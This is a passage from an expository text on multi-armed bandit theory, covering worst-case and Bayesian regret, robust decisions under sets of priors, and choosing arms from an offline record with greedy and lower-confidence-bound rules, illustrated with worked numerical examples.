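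A method can perform much better than its proven guarantee. Kolnogorov and colleagues also studied mirror descent, which adjusts each arm's chance of being pulled after every payout. For 10,000 success-or-failure pulls, the proven upper limit on its regret is about 236. In simulations with 10,000 runs for each setting, its normalised worst-case regret was equivalent to about 100, which is still three times the optimum.

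### More than two arms

With $K$ arms, the chooser has to divide the same $n$ pulls among more possibilities. Suppose all the arms have the same mean. At least one of them gets no more than $n/K$ pulls on average. Now raise that arm's mean by about $\sqrt{K/n}$. Detecting a gap of this size takes about $n/K$ pulls of the arm, so the chooser often fails to notice, and the regret is of order

$$n\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} = \sqrt{Kn}.$$

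For $K = 10$ arms and $n = 10{,}000$ pulls, $\sqrt{Kn}$ is about 316, and the corresponding gap between the mean rewards of the best arm and the others is about 0.03. Lattimore notes in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that the MOSS algorithm achieves worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{Kn}$. MOSS pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. The better-known UCB algorithm does the same with a larger allowance for uncertainty, and its worst-case regret is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$.

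### Averaging over a prior

Worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt n$, but Bayesian regret under a fixed, smooth prior grows much more slowly. Suppose the gap between two arms is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Averaging the rough formula gives

$$\int_0^{1/\sqrt n} nd\,\mathrm{d}d + \int_{1/\sqrt n}^{1}\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac12 + \frac12\log n.$$

The average regret is about 5.1 for 10,000 pulls and 7.4 for a million, while the worst-case regret rises from 100 to 1,000. Regret is highest when the gap is near $1/\sqrt n$. As $n$ grows, the regret at such gaps rises, but the prior probability of a gap that small falls at the same rate. Gaps between 0.01 and 0.02 therefore contribute as much to the average as gaps between 0.4 and 0.8, about 0.69 in each case. A longer run adds more ranges that each contribute this amount, but the number of ranges grows only with $\log n$.

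The formula omits the regret from continuing to check the arm that looks worse. A good method keeps checking because the chooser could still be wrong after $1/d^2$ pulls, and a permanent mistake would add $nd$ to the regret. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) gives the regret of two standard methods at a fixed gap as about $(2/d)\log n$ for normal payouts with unit noise. Using this in place of $1/d$ changes the average regret to roughly $(\log n)^2$.

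With 10,000 pulls, the average-case order $(\log n)^2$ is 85 and the worst-case order $\sqrt{n}$ is 100. With 100 million pulls, they are 339 and 10,000. So the growth rates alone don't show that a run of moderate length will go better on average than in the worst case. That depends on the constants and the prior.

The two figures can describe the same method, so slower growth does not mean that Bayesian methods learn faster. The worst-case calculation uses a new, smaller gap each time $n$ increases, whereas a fixed prior gives the gaps the same distribution for every $n$.

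A fixed prior can still put most of its weight on gaps that are hard for the planned number of pulls. A website that has already tested dozens of headlines may be comparing very similar versions. If the gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.02, the rough formula gives an average of about 60 for 10,000 pulls, compared with 5.1 under the wider prior.

### Computing a worst-case prior

The least favourable prior for two normal arms is concentrated on two values of the gap between their means. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for worst-case priors among Beta distributions, the family used earlier for the unknown treatment. Each arm either succeeds or fails, and its success rate has its own Beta prior. The paper measures regret because maximin can't distinguish between strategies when every arm might always fail.

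Kleine Buening and colleagues let the run continue forever rather than fixing the number of pulls, and each payout counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the weights add up to 10, so roughly the first ten pulls matter most. The best average-case plan for this version is known. It gives each arm a score, called its Gittins index, and pulls the arm with the highest score. They could therefore calculate the Bayesian regret of the best plan for each prior and look for the prior that made that regret largest.

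The first experiment fixed one arm's prior and varied the other's. Regret was usually high when the two priors had about the same mean, and it seemed to be highest when the priors were identical. Less informative priors also gave higher regret. This makes sense because a chooser with identical, uninformative priors has no initial reason to prefer either arm and much to learn about both.

They then let both priors vary. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst prior was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm, which puts only slightly more probability near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). With more arms or a higher $\gamma$, both parameters increased, which moves probability towards one half.

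The effect of $\gamma$ fits the earlier calculation. When only about ten pulls matter, the hard gaps between success rates are large, and a spread-out prior makes them likely. When more pulls matter, the hard gaps are smaller, so a prior has to keep the success rates close together to make them likely. The search covered only independent Beta priors, so a prior that links the arms, such as Kolnogorov's, could be worse.

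Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested problems in which each choice affects the situation the chooser faces next. With 16 possible environments, the minimax-regret plan had much lower worst-case regret than the best plan for a uniform prior. In a larger test, with five situations, two actions and 1,000 steps, they compared three plans under six priors. Their approximate minimax plan was the most robust overall, although their search method isn't guaranteed to find the true minimax plan.

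### The cost of protecting one arm

A company testing new strategies may want to be sure of losing very little if its existing strategy is the best. Lattimore shows that this protection requires accepting larger possible losses if another strategy is best. If a method's worst-case regret is $B$ when one particular arm is best, then its worst-case regret when some other arm is best must be of order at least $nK/B$.

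An example with two arms shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 pulls and the company wants regret of at most 10 whenever the existing strategy is best. If the new strategy is worse by 0.1, the company can try it at most 100 times. But it takes about 100 pulls to detect a gap of 0.1, so if the new strategy is better by slightly less than 0.1, the company may never find out. It then loses almost 0.1 on nearly every pull, or about 1,000 in total. Treating the arms equally would have kept regret on the order of 100 in both cases.

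In general, the company can afford $B/d$ pulls of the new arm and needs $1/d^2$, so it misses gaps below $1/B$ and risks a regret of $n/B$. With more arms, the same budget has to cover tests of all the others. If $B_i$ is the worst-case regret when arm $i$ is best, Lattimore's condition, up to constants, is

$$B_i \ge \min\Big(n,\ \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{n}{B_j}\Big).$$

For ten arms and 10,000 pulls, equal treatment allows a $B_i$ of about 300 for every arm. Reducing one arm's figure tenfold, to 30, can mean raising the other nine tenfold, to 3,000. These numbers show only the scale, because the constants in Lattimore's proofs are as large as 252.

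He also simulated 5,000 pulls of two arms with a biased version of MOSS, designed for a regret of order 17 when the first arm is best and 292 when the second is. As the theory predicts, it did much better than ordinary MOSS when the first arm was best and much worse when the second was. In a test with ten arms, the biased version did better when either of the two most favoured arms was best and worse when any of the other eight was.

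The increase in regret for the other arms is this large because the chooser sees only the payout of the arm pulled. If the chooser could see what every arm would have paid in each round, they could learn about an arm without pulling it. Lattimore notes that a method could then keep its regret constant for one favoured arm while barely increasing its regret for the rest. An investor who can follow the prices of shares they don't own is closer to this situation than a doctor who sees only the result of the treatment given.

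### Rare runs with large regret

All the regret figures so far, including the worst-case ones, are averages over runs, so they don't limit the regret in a single unlucky run.

Fan and Glynn study algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible, in proportion to $\log n$, for every fixed set of arms. They prove that for many reward distributions, including normal ones, the regret of such an algorithm must have a heavy tail. The probability that regret exceeds $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$, up to values of $x$ proportional to $n$.

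These bad runs usually begin when the best arm has unusually low payouts in its first few pulls. The algorithm then pulls it so rarely that it may not recover before the run ends. An arm that appears to be worse by a large amount $D$ gets only about $(2/D^2)\log n$ pulls. The chance that this many payouts average $D$ below their true mean is roughly

$$\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2}\cdot\frac{2\log n}{D^2}\right) = \frac1n.$$

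The small amount of exploration that keeps average regret low also leaves about a $1/n$ chance of very high regret. Success-or-failure payouts can't be arbitrarily low, so the tail of the regret distribution is generally lighter with them, though still heavy.

Average regret hardly reflects this risk. With a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 pulls, regret in typical runs averages about 37, with a standard deviation of about 17. If one run in 10,000 stays with the worse arm throughout, its regret is 5,000, but this adds only 0.5 to the average. It raises the average squared regret from about 1,650 to about 4,150. Someone for whom a loss twice as large is more than twice as bad could therefore judge the algorithm very differently from someone who looks only at average regret.

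The algorithms are also sensitive to wrong assumptions about noise. If the best arm's payouts vary more than the algorithm assumes, an unlucky start is more likely, and expected regret can grow as a power of $n$ instead of as $\log n$. With enough extra variation, regret grows almost in proportion to $n$.

More exploration makes very high regret much less likely. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying exploration by $1+b$ makes the tail of the regret distribution fall about as fast as $1/x^{1+b}$. Doubling the exploration roughly doubles the typical regret in the example, to about 74, but reduces the chance of a disastrous run from around $1/n$ to around $1/n^2$. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for most high-stakes uses.

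### How much the allocation varies

Two runs can have the same regret but divide the pulls very differently. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, simulated two identical arms, each with a 50% chance of success. They used Thompson sampling, which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. Across 20,000 runs of 5,000 pulls each, the number of pulls of the first arm covered almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000. Regret was zero in every run because the arms were equally good.

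This matters when the arms are people. If a platform uses a bandit algorithm to decide whose videos to recommend, two equally good creators could get very different audiences by luck. Chen and Lu measure *allocation variability* as the largest standard deviation, across arms, of the number of pulls. They prove that for any method whose worst-case regret per pull goes to zero,

$$\text{worst-case regret} \times \text{worst-case allocation variability} \ \ge\ \text{a constant} \times n^{3/2}$$

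once $n$ is large enough.

A method with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt n$ must therefore have allocation variability of order $n$, the largest possible order. For example, suppose a method's regret over 10,000 pulls never exceeds 100. If the two arms are identical and the method treats them alike, each gets 5,000 pulls on average, but an arm that is worse by 0.04 can get at most $100/0.04 = 2{,}500$. Somewhere between gaps of 0 and 0.04, a change in the gap too small for the method to detect reliably must change that arm's average number of pulls by many hundreds. Because the method can't reliably distinguish those two gaps, the number of pulls must vary widely between runs.

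Extra exploration can also reduce this variability, but this adds much more regret than reducing the risk of disastrous runs does. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the variability over 10,000 pulls from 10,000 to 1,000 requires raising worst-case regret from 100 to 1,000. Chen and Lu show that a version of UCB with a larger allowance for uncertainty can achieve any such trade-off, up to logarithmic factors. Pulling the arms in turn eliminates the variability, but regret then grows in proportion to $n$.

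Someone who cares only about total reward can mostly ignore this problem. For two arms, Chen and Lu find that the worst-case standard deviation of *regret* stays near $\sqrt n$ however much their algorithm explores. The pull counts vary most when the arms are nearly equal, and the choice between them then has little effect on reward. The harm falls on the creators, and a platform that measures only viewers' satisfaction would not notice it.

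The variation also affects later analysis of the data. Researchers often justify ordinary confidence intervals for an arm's mean by showing that the number of times the arm is pulled settles close to a predictable value. Chen and Lu prove that no algorithm with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt n$ has this property for every set of arms. UCB has it, but in simulations the distribution of its averages was still noticeably far from normal after 100,000 pulls.

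## Exploring when the odds themselves are uncertain

So far the average-case rule has needed one prior, and the worst-case rules have used none. A chooser can also take a middle position by holding a set of priors. For example, they might put the probability that an untried arm is good between 20% and 60%.

The best-known evidence that people think this way is the Ellsberg paradox, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses to motivate sets of priors. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People usually value a bet that pays \$100 on red the same as one that pays \$100 on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less when the ball comes from the second urn. No single prior produces this pattern. If red has probability $u$ in the second urn, the two bets are worth $100u$ and $100(1-u)$ dollars. These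 add up to \$100, so the bets can't both be worth less than \$50.

A set of priors does produce it. Suppose the chooser thinks the probability of red is between 40% and 60%, and values each bet by its lowest expected payoff over that range. Both bets are then worth $40. Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it a set of axioms in 1989. With $P$ for the set of priors, the rule is

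$$\max_a \min_{p \in P} \sum_R p(R)\,R(a).$$

This is the maximin rule with an uncertainty set $P$ of probability distributions. If $P$ contains one prior, the rule becomes the expected-reward rule. If $P$ contains every prior, it becomes maximin over the reward functions themselves, because the least favourable prior for each arm puts all its weight on that arm's worst reward function. Between these extremes, a wider set makes the chooser more cautious.

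Randomizing can help here, as it did in the three-arm table. If the chooser tosses a fair coin and bets on red after heads and black after tails, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. The coin plan is therefore worth $50, while each bet alone is worth only $40.

### When an untried arm is worth a pull

Suppose a safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 per pull. An unknown arm gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, so one pull reveals which. The chooser has $n$ pulls left.

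If the unknown arm is good, trying it and staying with it earns $n$ instead of $n/2$, a gain of $n/2$. If it is bad, the chooser loses 0.5 on that pull and goes back to the safe arm. With probability $p$ of a good arm, the average gain from trying is

$$p\cdot\frac n2 - (1-p)\cdot\frac12 = \frac{p(n+1)-1}{2},$$

which is positive when $n > 1/p - 1$. Waiting before trying doesn't help, since it leaves fewer pulls in which to use the answer.

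At $p = 0.4$ the chooser needs more than 1.5 pulls, so trying is worthwhile when at least two remain. If the set of priors runs from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain from trying is lowest at 0.2, so a worst-case chooser tries only when at least five pulls remain and is indifferent at four. The top of the range does not affect this choice for any $n$, even if it rises from 0.6 to 0.99.

| Pulls left | Average gain from trying, $p = 0.4$ | Lowest average gain, $p$ from 0.2 to 0.6 | Largest regret if the chooser tries | Largest regret if the chooser never tries |
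|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 |

If the set includes $p = 0$, the chooser never tries the unknown arm, however many pulls remain. With 1,000 pulls left, that gives up about 200 in average reward by the estimate of someone who puts the probability at 0.4. This chooser never collects data on the arm, whereas the maximin chooser in the treatment example ignored data it already had. Raising the lower limit from 0 to 0.001 would make trying the arm worthwhile at 1,000 pulls. A chooser who uses this rule therefore has to decide whether a good arm is impossible or just very unlikely, a distinction that would hardly matter to someone with a single prior of 0.4.

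Minimax regret gives a very different answer. Trying has a regret of at most 0.5, while never trying has a regret of up to $n/2$, so the chooser tries as soon as more than one pull remains. The the choice is the same if the chooser averages regret under each prior from 0.2 to 0.6 and minimizes the largest average. Trying then has an average regret of at most 0.4, while never trying has one of up to $0.3n$.

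A minimax-regret chooser who can randomise would try the arm with probability $n/(n+1)$, which makes expected regret the same whether the arm is good or bad. The least favourable prior is $p = 1/(n+1)$. With 99 pulls left ($n = 99$), the chooser behaves like someone who gives the arm a 1% chance of being good, yet tries it with 99% probability.

### Two ways of finding out

In that example, only one arm could provide information. *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) presents a bandit with four arms and two pulls in which the chooser must also decide how to learn. There are two possible reward functions, and $R_1$ has a prior probability of 60%.

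| Arm | Under $R_1$ | Under $R_2$ | Average for one pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 every time | 0 every time | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 every time | −0.5 every time | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise −1 | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise −1 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise −1 | 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise −1 | −0.12 |

One pull of arm 1 or arm 2 shows for certain which reward function is true. Arm 1 carries almost no risk, while arm 2 may gain or lose 0.5. Once the chooser knows the true function, it should pull whichever of arms 3 and 4 averages 0.6 under that function, since the other averages −0.6. Pulling arm 3 or 4 also gives some evidence about which function is true, but that evidence can mislead.

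For a single pull, arm 3 has the best average reward. With two pulls, it is better to use the first to learn about the arms. The next table shows the total reward for each first arm if the chooser then pulls the arm that looks best given the first result.

| First pull | Total under $R_1$ | Total under $R_2$ | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Arm 2 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
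| Arm 3 | 0.96 | −0.24 | 0.48 | −0.24 |
| Arm 4 | −0.24 | 0.96 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

The expected-reward rule starts with arm 2, and maximin starts with arm 1. Either pull reveals the true function, so the two choices differ only in the reward given up to learn it. A planner who ignored the first result would do best to pull arm 3 twice, for an average of just 0.24.

Sharma and colleagues control caution with a measure from finance called *conditional value at risk*, which averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the possibilities. This amounts to using a set of priors, because it lets an imagined opponent multiply each function's prior probability by anything up to $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the opponent can't change the prior. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the probability of $R_1$ can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, and at 0.4 or below it can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

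With these payoffs, extra caution changes the plan only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.73. Opening with arm 2 has the higher average as long as $R_1$ has a probability above 5/11, and the opponent can push the probability that low only when $\alpha$ is below this threshold. The best guarantee then comes from opening with arm 1 with probability 10/11 and with arm 2 otherwise, which yields about 0.55 under either function. A planner at $\alpha = 0.8$ therefore behaves exactly like one with no caution.

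Sharma and colleagues expected a risk-neutral planner to choose arm 2 and thought a cautious one might prefer arm 1. They reported rewards rather than arm choices, but the rewards are consistent with this prediction. As $\alpha$ fell, the average reward under the prior fell and the reward under the less favourable function rose. The cautious plans were also more robust when the true probabilities differed from the prior. Planners that couldn't use the first result did consistently worse.

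A repeat of the test used a simulated patient with 20 levels of health, three treatments and 15 possible patterns of response. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.6 lowered average reward under the stated prior only slightly and made the plan noticeably less sensitive to errors in that prior. The patterns were randomly generated, so the result is little evidence about real medicine, but it suggests that moderate caution need not lower average reward much when there are many hypotheses.

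### Plans reversed by news

A chooser with a set of priors can make a plan and then want to abandon it after learning something, no matter what they learn. The treatment example included a case of this for minimax regret, and the second urn gives a simpler one.

Suppose the chooser can either follow the coin plan or take $45. Before the toss, the coin plan is worth $50, so the chooser prefers it. If the coin lands heads, the chooser has a bet on red, which is worth $40, and now prefers the $45. If it lands tails, the chooser has a bet on black, which is also worth $40, and again prefers the $45. Both results reverse the decision, even though the toss provides no information about the urn.

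The chooser would therefore pay up to $5 to commit to the bet before seeing the coin. An expected-reward chooser would pay nothing to commit, because its plans don't reverse in this way.

No such reversal occurs with the safe arm and the unknown arm, because a reversal requires the priors in the set to still disagree after new information arrives. One pull of the unknown arm moves every prior strictly between 0 and 1 to the same value, either 0 or 1, which ends their disagreement.

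One remedy is to work backwards. The chooser first values each later position by its worst case, then uses those values to judge the earlier choice. With this method, called the *robust Bellman equation*, the chooser values the coin plan at $40 from the start and takes the $45. The decision is now consistent, but the chooser is more pessimistic than the original set of priors allowed, because the calculation assumes that red has probability 0.4 if the coin lands heads and 0.6 if it lands tails, as though the coin could affect the urn.

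The economists Strotz and Pollak developed another remedy, in which the chooser predicts their own later choices and takes them as given. Here, the chooser foresees taking the $45 after the toss and picks the best present action given that. This avoids unpleasant surprises, but the earlier and later preferences still conflict, so the chooser would still pay for a way to commit.

The chooser can also keep to the original plan by continuing to count what would have happened under the other result. After heads, sticking with the plan has an average of $50 over both sides of the coin. Taking the $45 now, while still betting on black after tails, has a worst-case average of $22.50 + $20 = $42.50, so the chooser keeps the bet. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a form of belief that can store this information, in which each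 member of the set combines a probability part with a constant called an offset. The drawback is that the chooser must care about what they would have won if the coin had landed the other way, which many people would find harder to accept than an occasional change of mind.

### A score for each arm

In a bandit problem, the chooser's pulls determine what information arrives and in what order, so reversals are harder to rule out. This could also remove a convenient feature of the Gittins index, the score that, in the search for worst-case priors, gave the best average-case plan for discounted payouts. When the arms are independent and each has a single prior, an arm's score depends only on its own record.

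The score is the best average reward per discounted pull that the arm can offer to someone free to stop at any time. The right to stop is what makes exploration valuable, because the chooser can leave a bad arm early and stay with a good one. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, extend the index to choosers with sets of priors. They write it in terms of costs, and in terms of rewards it becomes

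$$\max_{\tau}\ \min_{p \in P}\ \frac{E_p\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{E_p\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\gamma^t\right]},$$

where $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop, $r_t$ is the reward from the arm's $t$-th pull, and $\gamma$ is again the discount from one pull to the next.

For the arm that always pays 1 or always pays 0, the best stopping rule is to leave after a 0 and otherwise stay for ever. With a single prior $p$, the index is then

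$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-\gamma)}.$$

This rises with $p$, so a chooser with a set of priors uses the lowest one. The safe arm's index is always 0.5.

| Discount $\gamma$ | Index at $p = 0.4$ | Index with $p$ from 0.2 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The index rises down each column because, as the future matters more, there are more pulls in which to use what the chooser learns from the first. It falls across each row when the chooser holds a set of priors instead of one. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the index is above 0.5 for the chooser with a single prior, who tries the arm, and below 0.5 for the chooser with a set of priors, who doesn't. At $\gamma = 0.9$, both try it. The chooser with a set of priors switches at $\gamma = 0.75$, where the discounted future is worth four pulls in total, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

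Standard bandit methods are optimistic and favour arms whose average rewards are uncertain, while theories of aversion to uncertainty favour arms that the chooser knows well. This conflict led Cohen and Treetanthiploet to study the problem. In their numerical example, they report that their index produced optimistic behaviour in some conditions and pessimistic behaviour in others, and compared well with existing methods.

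Whether following the index is optimal depends on how optimality is defined. Caro and Gupta earlier proposed a robust index of this kind and found that it need not solve the robust Bellman equation. In that equation, the imagined opponent can set one arm's odds according to the state of the other arms, so an arm's score can depend on more than its own record. Cohen and Treetanthiploet instead give each arm its own set of priors and keep the arms independent. This preserves the index but makes the chooser's valuations inconsistent over time.

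They therefore prove a weaker property, *C-optimality*. Roughly, the index plan is best for a chooser who also receives a particular series of side payments, each known one step ahead. Side payments that don't depend on the chooser's decisions don't change an expected-reward chooser's preferences, but they can reverse a worst-case chooser's. Suppose arm H has a mean between 4 and 5, and arm G has a mean between 3 and 9. The maxmin chooser prefers H because its lowest possible mean is higher. If the chooser must also hand over the average of the two arms' means, choosing H leaves (H − G)/2, which is −2.5 at worst. Choosing G leaves (G − H)/2, which is −1 at worst, so the chooser now prefers G. The theorem justifies using the index, but it doesn't guarantee the best worst-case total for a chooser who gets no such payments.

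### Learning the set itself

So far, the chooser has known the set of priors and only had to act on it. Kosoy studies a chooser who must learn it. Each arm has a fixed *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Each time the chooser pulls an arm, nature picks any distribution in that arm's set, possibly in response to everything that has happened, and draws the outcome from it. The chooser knows a list of hypotheses about which set belongs to which arm, but not which hypothesis is true.

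In Kosoy's example, a city sets its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are fixed but unknown. The split of trips between beach and cinema can change unpredictably with the weather, the films or the lights. The city can learn the two averages from experience, but for the split it can only prepare for the worst case.

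All the leisure traffic might take whichever road has the longer waits, so the setting with the best worst case treats the two junctions alike. If beach drivers waited less than cinema drivers, the city could lengthen the red light on the beach road and help the third road without making the worst case worse.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst case within each one. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, it finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward and pulls the arm that is best under that hypothesis. It repeats this arm until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses, then repeats the process with the rest. Kosoy proves that regret grows like $\sqrt N$ over $N$ pulls, up to logarithmic factors, when the hypotheses have a suitable linear structure. If they are also separated by a large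 enough gap, regret grows only logarithmically.

In these results, regret compares the chooser's reward with the best *guaranteed* reward under the true hypothesis, rather than the usual benchmark of what the best arm would actually have given. Suppose nature can make one arm's mean anything from 0.3 to 0.9, and another arm always gives 0.4. A chooser who always pulls the second has no regret, even if the first would have given 0.9 every time. This measure may be enough for the city, since the mayor wants traffic that moves on the worst days, but it would not satisfy a trader who missed a year of high returns.

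The linear structure excludes some natural cases. Kosoy says the regret bounds are often poor when the chooser sees only the reward and each hypothesis is only a lower bound on an arm's average reward. The chooser usually needs to observe something besides the reward, such as the number of cars on each road.

Later papers have continued this work. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) cites Kosoy's thesis, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies how much computation robust bandits require, which the thesis had left open. The 2026 paper compares them with *smoothed* online learning, where an opponent chooses the data but can't concentrate it too heavily on a few cases. A robust-bandit learner has to discover the credal set, which a smoothed learner knows in advance. But the smoothed learner has to match the best hypothesis in hindsight, which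 is harder than matching the guaranteed reward.

### Guarding against one kind of uncertainty

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, objects that maxmin expected utility isn't really a cautious rule. It takes the worst case over the priors but averages over chance within each prior. Someone using it can therefore be very defensive about which prior is right and still gamble freely on chance.

In a version of his example, a steady arm pays 2 under one reward function and 10 under another. A wild arm loses 1,000 with probability 99% and wins 99,300 with probability 1%, whichever function is true, so its mean is 3. If the chooser has no idea which function is true, the lowest mean is 2 for the steady arm and 3 for the wild one. A chooser who follows the rule therefore picks the wild arm and almost always loses 1,000. Someone who gave the two functions equal probability would pick the steady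 arm, because its mean would then be 6.

Defenders can reply that the rule was never meant to protect against known odds. Kosoy describes the imagined opponent as a way to represent aversion to only the unquantifiable part of uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues defend the same division on practical grounds. They assume that the randomness within each model is well understood, while beliefs about which model is true are nearly always somewhat wrong, so it makes sense to guard against errors in those beliefs. This reason is good when someone has measured the odds within each model and guessed the odds that each model is true, but weaker when both are guesses.

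Soares thinks that the rewards should reflect caution. If losing 1,000 would be a disaster, its reward should be set much lower than −1,000, and neither rule would then take the gamble. This deals with the wild arm, but it can't reproduce the preference in the Ellsberg paradox. Both urns offer the same two results, $100 or nothing, so changing the value of money gives no reason to prefer the first urn for both colours. Soares would say that nobody should have that preference. The disagreement is about whether not knowing the odds is bad in itself, which experiments on how people behave can't settle.

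His other complaint is that the edges of the set are arbitrary and can matter enormously. For example, suppose a tennis match between two badly matched players has already finished, and the chooser doesn't know which of them was stronger. A perfectly informed person would put the probability that Anabel won at either 0 or 1. If the chooser's set contains both, a chooser who follows the rule will reject a bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in their favour. The rule fails in the same way when the set includes $p = 0$ and the chooser never tries the unknown arm.

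A narrower range avoids that result, but the chooser then has to justify its limits, and "between 0.2 and 0.6" may be as hard to defend as "0.4". Still, a range can be easier to defend than a single figure. With ten pulls left, the chooser tries the unknown arm whenever the lower limit is above 1/11, so people who disagree about the exact range can often agree on the choice. With two pulls left, they need to agree on whether the lower limit is above 1/3.

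Soares also says that the rule keeps the chooser defensive forever, however favourable the environment turns out to be, whereas an expected-reward chooser becomes defensive only when it has evidence of an opponent. Kosoy's framework partly answers this objection, because the chooser discards hypotheses that don't fit the data and can learn that an arm's guaranteed reward is high. But a long run of good luck doesn't make the chooser any less defensive within the credal set of the true hypothesis. Even if traffic had split evenly between the beach and the cinema every day for ten years, the city would still set its lights for a day when everyone goes to the beach.

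## Choosing from a fixed record of past pulls

Often someone must choose an arm using only a record of past pulls, without testing anything further. Researchers call this the *offline* or *batch* bandit problem. The record might be a hospital's years of treatment records, or a website's logs of the adverts it showed and the clicks they got. The problem resembles choosing a treatment after a trial, but nobody designed the record to compare the arms, so one arm may have thousands of pulls and another only one.

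The obvious method is Manski's empirical success rule, known here as the greedy rule, which picks the arm with the highest average reward in the data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which this rule fails. The best arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, and the record contains very few pulls of these arms.

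### One lucky pull

Suppose the record has 500 pulls, 490 of the steady arm and one of each of ten other arms. If any of those ten pulls gave a reward of 1, the greedy rule picks an arm with an average of 1. All ten fail with probability $0.75^{10}$, about 0.06, so the rule picks a wrong arm with probability 0.94. Each mistake lowers the expected reward by 0.25, so the average regret is 0.24, only slightly less than the 0.25 from picking one of the ten arms at random.

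A longer record doesn't help the greedy rule if the extra pulls all go to the steady arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any record length of at least 500 pulls, there is a problem in which the best arm gets over 90% of the pulls on average and the greedy rule still has regret of almost 0.3.

The lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule subtracts a penalty from each arm's average before comparing them. With $K$ arms and $n_a$ pulls of arm $a$, their penalty is

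$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2n_a}}.$$

Here $\delta$ limits the chance that any arm's true mean lies further from its average than the penalty. They set it to $1/N$, where $N$ is the total number of pulls. With 11 arms and 500 pulls, the figures are:

| Arm | Pulls | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady arm | 490 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Other arm, pull succeeded | 1 | 1 | 2.16 | −1.16 |
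| Other arm, pull failed | 1 | 0 | 2.16 | −2.16 |

LCB therefore picks the steady arm whatever the other ten pulls paid. An arm that had succeeded every time would need about 14 pulls to overtake it. (The rule gives an arm with no pulls an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so an untried arm ranks above one that paid 1 on its only pull. This oddity is harmless here because the steady arm beats both.)

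### A promising arm that LCB rejects

LCB still picks the steady arm if the ten arms are replaced with a single one that has succeeded in 9 of its 10 pulls. With two arms and 500 pulls, the new arm's penalty is 0.62 and its lower bound is 0.28, below the steady arm's 0.41.

This choice looks like a mistake. An arm with a success rate of one half or less would do this well only about 1% of the time. Someone who began with a uniform prior would now expect a success rate of 0.83 and give the arm less than a 1% chance of being worse than the steady one. By that estimate, LCB gives up 0.33 in average reward to avoid that small risk. LCB would pick the arm after 18 successes in 20 pulls, which is the same success rate.

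Which arm LCB picks depends on $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.1$, the promising arm's lower bound rises to 0.47 and the steady arm's to 0.44, so LCB picks the promising arm. It still rejects the arm with one lucky pull, whose lower bound would be −0.64. A milder penalty therefore leads to sensible choices on both records, though it gives a weaker guarantee. Setting $\delta$ to $1/N$ also means, oddly, that further pulls of the steady arm raise the penalty on the promising one.

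### Why the greedy rule is not the average-case rule

The greedy rule and the expected-reward rule are easy to confuse because both use averages. The greedy rule averages the payouts in the record, while the expected-reward rule averages over the posterior, which also depends on the prior.

Suppose the chooser thinks that arms like the ten rarely tried ones usually succeed about a quarter of the time, and represents this by the prior Beta(1, 3), which has a mean of 0.25. By the updating formula used for the unknown treatment, one success in one pull raises the expected success rate to $(1+1)/(4+1) = 0.4$, which is below 0.5, so the expected-reward rule picks the steady arm. With the same prior, 9 successes in 10 pulls give 10/14, about 0.71, and the rule picks the promising arm. The rule chooses correctly in both cases without subtracting anything for uncertainty.

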